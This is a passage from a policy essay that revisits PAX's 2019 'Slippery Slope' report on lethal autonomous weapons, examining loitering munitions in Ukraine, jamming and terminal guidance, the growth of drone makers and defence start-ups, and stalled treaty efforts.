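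STM's advertising has since become much bolder. In July 2025, STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargus found a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers, split into two groups of three and attacked both targets. The company wrote that each drone could make its own decisions without a central command unit. It also wrote that the swarm attacked "designated targets", but did not explain who had designated them. In a statement by STM (2026), Güleryüz said that twenty Kargus with live ammunition achieved the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" at the EFES-2026 military exercise.

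This is marketing, and there are no civilians present in an exercise. Still, Güleryüz called human involvement an ethical matter in 2021, and five years later the same executive was presenting full autonomy as a source of national pride. Other companies had dropped the word "autonomous" when it became controversial, but STM evidently thinks the word helps sell its products.

### Ukraine and the effect of jamming

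The war in Ukraine is better evidence than any exercise. Slijper listed the Russian Lancet, under the name "Lantset", only months after its maker ZALA Aero first showed it in June 2019. The larger version carried a 3-kilogram warhead and could fly for 40 minutes. ZALA also had software for recognising objects in video, which it said increased the area covered in one flight 60-fold. Russia has used the Lancet widely since 2022, especially against artillery. Slijper was right to take this class of weapon seriously, but the Lancet's success is weak evidence that people have lost control, because an operator has usually picked the target on a video screen.

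Many smaller drones in Ukraine now have terminal guidance, in which software steers the last stretch of flight, usually after a person has chosen the target. The operator marks a truck on the screen, for example, and the software follows its image and keeps steering if jamming or the terrain cuts the radio link. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming.

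How much control the operator loses depends mainly on when the machine takes over. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Little is likely to change in that time, and the operator has seen the target, so the attack resembles one with an ordinary guided missile. If the link fails 5 kilometres away, the drone flies alone for three minutes. The operator may not have seen the target by then, in which case the drone cannot just follow an image and has to find something to attack. Jamming can therefore turn terminal guidance into target selection, which is the kind of gradual change Slijper feared.

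Russia appears to have gone furthest in this direction. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a newsletter on the war, reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Kryzhanivska also writes, drawing on research by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the investigators at Molfar, that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts suspect that Russia has been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate such systems for later attacks.

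This doesn't show that a machine chose what the drones hit in Kyiv, since autonomous guidance can mean only that a drone finds its way to a place a person selected. But it is a marked change from 2021, when the International Committee of the Red Cross told states that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The committee also warned that militaries were interested in using them in cities.

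Armies can sometimes overcome jamming without making their weapons more autonomous. Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, so the operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. But the cable limits where the drone can go, and it doesn't help weapons that fly hundreds of kilometres.

### Whether a person still chooses

The obvious objection to Slijper's argument is that, seven years later, a person still chooses the target in most of these attacks. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also seems to think the loss of human control is still to come. In October 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported his warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

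The counterargument is that this choice can leave a person with little say over the attack. If jamming cuts the link after an operator has marked a truck, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a child climbs out. Speed also reduces the time to think. In *AI: Seek and Destroy*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) write that human oversight of targeting software in recent wars, including Israel's Lavender, often shrinks to a "multi-second rubber stamp". Lavender falls outside PAX's definition because it recommends targets and is not itself a weapon. But it could leave a person with less real control than terminal guidance does, because a drone operator at least looks at the target.

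The objection holds for the short, final dive, where the human choice is recent and specific. It is much weaker for long flights without a link, for which Russia is reportedly building weapons that select their own targets. The pressure described in Slijper's second premise is therefore real, but it depends heavily on distance and jamming, and armies sometimes resist it. In the third premise, Slijper was right about the technology but said too little about reliability. It is also hard to know how often anyone has taken the last step because, as UNIDIR pointed out after Libya, an autonomous drone looks like any other drone.

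## Who builds these weapons now, and under what rules

Slijper thought loitering munitions were the weapons most likely to become fully autonomous. He wrote that the numbers of producers and types had "risen exponentially" over the previous ten years, but gave no totals. Gettinger's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists 218 models with their makers and countries and, for all but two, the year the maker unveiled them.

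| Period | Models unveiled | Countries with at least one model by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 89 | 21 |
| 2020 | 9 | 23 |
| 2021 | 45 | 26 |
| 2022 | 51 | 30 |
| January to May 2023 | 22 | 32 |

The total more than doubled in about three and a half years. India had no model on the list before 2020 and 14 by May 2023, and Ukraine went from two to 15. The study accompanying the database found more than 120 companies and other bodies developing or producing such drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *One-way attack drone market growing at a considerable rate*. Much less changed in Israel, which led the market early. Slijper discussed four Israeli producers, and *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists five major ones.

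Slijper's first premise, that more companies in more countries would build these weapons, therefore holds for attack drones. It is harder to say how much of the growth involves autonomy, because the database has no column for who or what selects the target. The database includes Iran's Shahed-136, which normally flies to coordinates a person entered before launch, and drones built to ram other drones. It also includes designs that nobody bought. UVision had unveiled nine models of its Hero munition by 2019, but Slijper found no sign of concrete orders.

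Production has grown too. Poland's order for 1,000 Warmates was one of the larger purchases in Slijper's report. According to European Security & Defence's *Loitering munitions production scaling kicks into higher gear* (2025), the Florida company Aevex, which PAX had not surveyed, had delivered 5,000 Phoenix Ghost munitions to Ukraine by December 2024, at a peak rate of about 230 a month.

### Start-ups that stayed independent

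Slijper expected start-ups with niche products to "often be taken over at a later stage by one of the big producers". That was reasonable in 2019, when Boeing had bought three makers of autonomous vehicles and the Israeli company Rafael had just acquired Aeronautics, which makes the Orbiter 1K. Among the 50 surveyed companies, Leidos then bought Dynetics in 2020 and Teledyne bought the drone and sensor maker FLIR in 2021, though neither target was a start-up.

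Investors then made it much easier for young companies to stay independent. Venture capital funds put $29 billion into defence start-ups in 2025, nearly triple the 2020 figure, according to Struta (2026) of S&P Global. The number of investments rose from 414 in 2020 to a peak of 629 in 2024. Acquisitions in aerospace and defence peaked in 2021 and then fell in both number and value.

The fall in acquisitions is weaker evidence against Slijper's argument than it looks. The figures cover the whole sector, and Struta attributes the decline mainly to older suppliers having already completed most of their large mergers. Struta also suggests that these suppliers, whose share prices have risen, may start buying promising start-ups.

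The histories of the largest start-ups are better evidence. Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, bought Area-I, the maker of the Altius drones, in 2021. In March 2026, investors were reportedly preparing to invest another $4 billion in Anduril at a valuation of $60 billion. The German company Helsing, founded in 2021, began with military software but now also makes strike drones, and it bought the aircraft manufacturer Grob in 2025. People in the industry call such companies neo-primes, meaning young, investor-funded military technology companies large enough to compete with the "primes", the traditional big arms producers. Small companies are still being taken over, but the buyer may now be a fairly new company itself.

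Not all of the $29 billion is for autonomous weapons, since the total includes cybersecurity and space companies. Even Anduril earns much of its money from other work. It has taken over a US Army programme, worth up to $22 billion, to equip soldiers with digital headsets. Its contract to supply the US Marine Corps with more than 600 Bolt-M loitering munitions is worth $23.9 million, roughly a thousandth of that. Each Bolt-M costs at most about $40,000, compared with the estimated $28,000 that Poland paid for each Warmate.

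The neo-primes have not displaced the old companies either. Slijper profiled what were then the five largest arms producers: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. Together they had $159 billion in military revenue, more than a third of the total for the top 100. Four are still in the top five (Raytheon as part of RTX), and General Dynamics has replaced Boeing. The top 100's arms revenues rose again in 2024, mostly because of American and European companies, while SIPRI (2025) recorded a notable drop for Chinese ones.

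Several of the smaller companies on PAX's list have done well. AeroVironment confirmed in October 2023 that it had sent Ukraine "a very large number" of its Switchblade 300 munitions, and in 2024 it arranged for a Ukrainian partner to build the larger Switchblade 600. In 2025 it completed its purchase of another American defence company, BlueHalo, for about $4 billion. The US Marine Corps chose UVision's Hero-120 in 2021, and a year later UVision and Rheinmetall presented a small quadcopter munition, the Hero-R. Kratos's revenue grew from about $0.7 billion in 2019 to $1.1 billion in 2024, though its Valkyrie combat drone contributed little of this.

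Volvo sold Arquus, one of the four companies that PAX had rated "best practice", to the Belgian group John Cockerill in 2024. EDGE had already bought control of Milrem, so two of the four had changed hands within five years of making their promises to PAX.

### The makers PAX left out

"Slippery Slope" omits some companies that are important makers in 2026 because they barely existed in 2019. Helsing was founded two years later. The United Arab Emirates set up EDGE in the same month that PAX published the report, and by May 2023 Gettinger had listed nine attack drones from EDGE's subsidiaries.

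PAX left Anduril out of *Slippery Slope* because it had classed Anduril as a technology company, although Anduril unveiled its first drone interceptor in 2019. In its survey of technology companies, PAX had rated both Anduril and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, "high concern". Separating technology companies from arms producers made sense when technology companies mostly sold software to the producers that built the weapons, but Anduril makes both software and weapons.

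Other omissions follow from Slijper's reliance on rankings by arms revenue, which favour large companies that publish accounts. None of the 50 companies was Ukrainian, Indian or Iranian, although Iran's HESA had shown the Shahed-131, a smaller relative of the drone Russia now uses against Ukrainian cities, by 2014. Turkey's Baykar was also absent. Its TB2 drone has a remote pilot, which made it less relevant to a report on autonomy, but its success in several wars did much to persuade governments to buy drones. Slijper was looking for advanced technology, so paid less attention to producers whose main advantage was building simple weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

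### PAX's return to the subject

PAX gave up the division between technology and arms companies in June 2026. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* describes the two sectors as "now fusing" and examines both in one report. It covers 17 companies in four groups:

- AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia, which make computing hardware
- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which supply cloud services, software and generative AI
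- Anduril and Palantir, the two neo-primes
- BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, the five largest arms producers

All the companies in the new report except BAE are American. PAX and Privacy International deliberately chose the biggest companies and looked only briefly at China, so the report cannot show whether production has spread to more countries. Readers also cannot compare its results with the 30 "high concern" ratings from 2019, because it omits most of the companies PAX rated then, including STM and IAI.

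Much like Slijper, the report finds that the five arms producers are racing to build increasingly autonomous weapons and that companies in both sectors are abandoning their own ethical limits. PAX and Privacy International criticize Anduril and Palantir partly because they see a few companies with unusually close ties to government gaining a dangerous amount of influence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reaches a similar conclusion from American procurement data, which show military AI spending increasingly going to a handful of technology companies.

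The number of companies making weapons can grow, as it has for drones, while all of them come to depend on the same few suppliers. A small company can design an attack drone with commercial parts, but very few can supply advanced chips, large cloud networks or the most capable AI models. This matters for PAX's strategy of seeking promises from companies. If Nvidia or Amazon could find out how customers used its products, a limit that it enforced would affect far more weapons than one from Milrem.

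The larger change since 2019 is that PAX now worries about more than the weapons covered in *Slippery Slope*. *When algorithms go to war* also covers decision-support systems, such as Israel's Lavender, which propose targets to a person. These systems shorten the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and so leave less time to check the target.

The concern is sound, but the summary of key findings overstates it by saying, in PAX and Privacy International's words, that these systems make meaningful human control "impossible". An analyst with an hour to check one proposed target may know more about it than someone working without the software, though an analyst with hundreds of proposals a day probably knows much less. The danger comes from the number of targets and the time allowed for each, both of which are set by commanders.

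A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not solve this problem, because a government could obey it and still bomb targets from a list that a machine wrote. Diplomats have begun to discuss the matter separately. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is a briefing for talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly called for in a resolution on military AI in general. The briefing refers to the organisation's earlier research on the automated tools Israel has used in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

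### The rules

PAX asked governments for a treaty in 2019, and they still do not have one. The guiding principles that the CCW states adopted that November restated that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but created no new obligations. The expert group behind the principles was unusually open. SIPRI notes that all parties to the convention could take part, along with observer states, international bodies and NGOs. But under the consensus rule, any party could block a treaty.

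Supporters of a treaty therefore also went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023, it voted 152 to 4 for a resolution calling for urgent action on autonomous weapons and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, it voted 166 to 3 for a second resolution, which set up consultations in New York. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5. The United States, which had voted for the first two, joined Russia in voting against the third. None of the resolutions limits what anybody may build, and fewer governments support a ban than voted for these resolutions, since a government can want more talks without wanting a treaty.

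The United States relies on its own directive instead. The January 2023 version permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most new types before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon wrote these rules and can change them without Congress's approval. The Brennan Center finds gaps and loopholes in the wider rules on how the American military buys and uses AI.

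At their review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026, the CCW states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left open whether it would be a binding treaty or a political declaration, and the consensus rule meant that opponents of a treaty kept their veto. Supporters of a treaty still saw this as progress, because the states had previously agreed only to discuss the elements of an instrument.

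The governments that want a treaty give moral and strategic reasons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", and Austria has raised the same moral objection as PAX. Pakistan, one of the first states to demand a ban, has stressed that such weapons would make it easier to start a war.

Slijper counted 29 states in favour of a ban in 2019, including China. But in a 2018 position paper, China defined the weapons to be banned so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This was not the ban PAX wanted, and it would not cover the ASN-301, the Chinese munition that resembles the Harpy.

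The United States has argued that autonomy makes strikes more precise and that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. In 2021, it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. India voted against the 2023 resolution because it wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where the main military powers take part. India has a point, since a treaty without those powers would leave out the countries that build most of these weapons. But some of those powers have used the CCW's consensus rule to prevent a treaty.

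### The missing ban or the war

Slijper's fourth premise was that without a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, competition would push some producer to make them. Governments adopted no ban and the industry grew rapidly, but that doesn't show that the lack of a ban caused the growth. The war in Ukraine is the obvious alternative explanation, and it clearly accounts for much of the money and the volume of production. Struta connects the surge of start-ups with war in Europe and rising military budgets, and Gettinger's *One way attack* (2023) describes armed forces from Argentina to Estonia starting or speeding up their purchases of expendable armed drones.

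The growth began before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Makers unveiled 17 attack drones in 2019 and 45 in 2021. A likelier cause of this first jump is the war of autumn 2020, in which Azerbaijan used Harops and TB2s to defeat Armenia. The pandemic may exaggerate the jump, because arms fairs were cancelled in 2020, which probably delayed some announcements. Even so, makers unveiled an average of 27 a year across 2020 and 2021, well above the 17 in 2019.

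A ban would have done little to slow this growth, because most of the weapons would have stayed legal. An operator chooses the target for a Switchblade or a Warmate, so manufacturers could have kept selling both. A ban would have mattered for the move from these weapons to ones that choose their own targets, but the strongest pressure to make that move has come from jamming, which affects an army whether or not it has signed a treaty.

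Competition has been real, but in the United States the push comes from some of the best-funded suppliers, which justify it by the rivalry between states. Slijper's phrase "less responsible companies" suggests instead that obscure producers would undercut respectable ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how Shyam Sankar of Palantir called for a "defense Reformation" in how the government does business, and how Anduril published 7,000 words of policy proposals. The argument is that the threat from China requires the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster and with fewer regulations. A treaty that also bound China would weaken this argument considerably, though one that China stayed out of would probably strengthen it.

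The treaty against anti-personnel mines gives some idea of how a ban on autonomous weapons would have fared in wartime. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. If they would abandon an established ban on a weapon they had already given up, a new ban would have been under severe strain by then, especially among the countries closest to the war.

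But the mine treaty also restrained countries for a quarter of a century, including some that never signed it, and most of its members have stayed. A ban on autonomous weapons might have had less effect at the front than on what European companies sold abroad and what their banks would finance. Companies such as QinetiQ and Arquus, which had already promised to keep humans in control, would have had a law to cite when a customer asked for weapons without that control.
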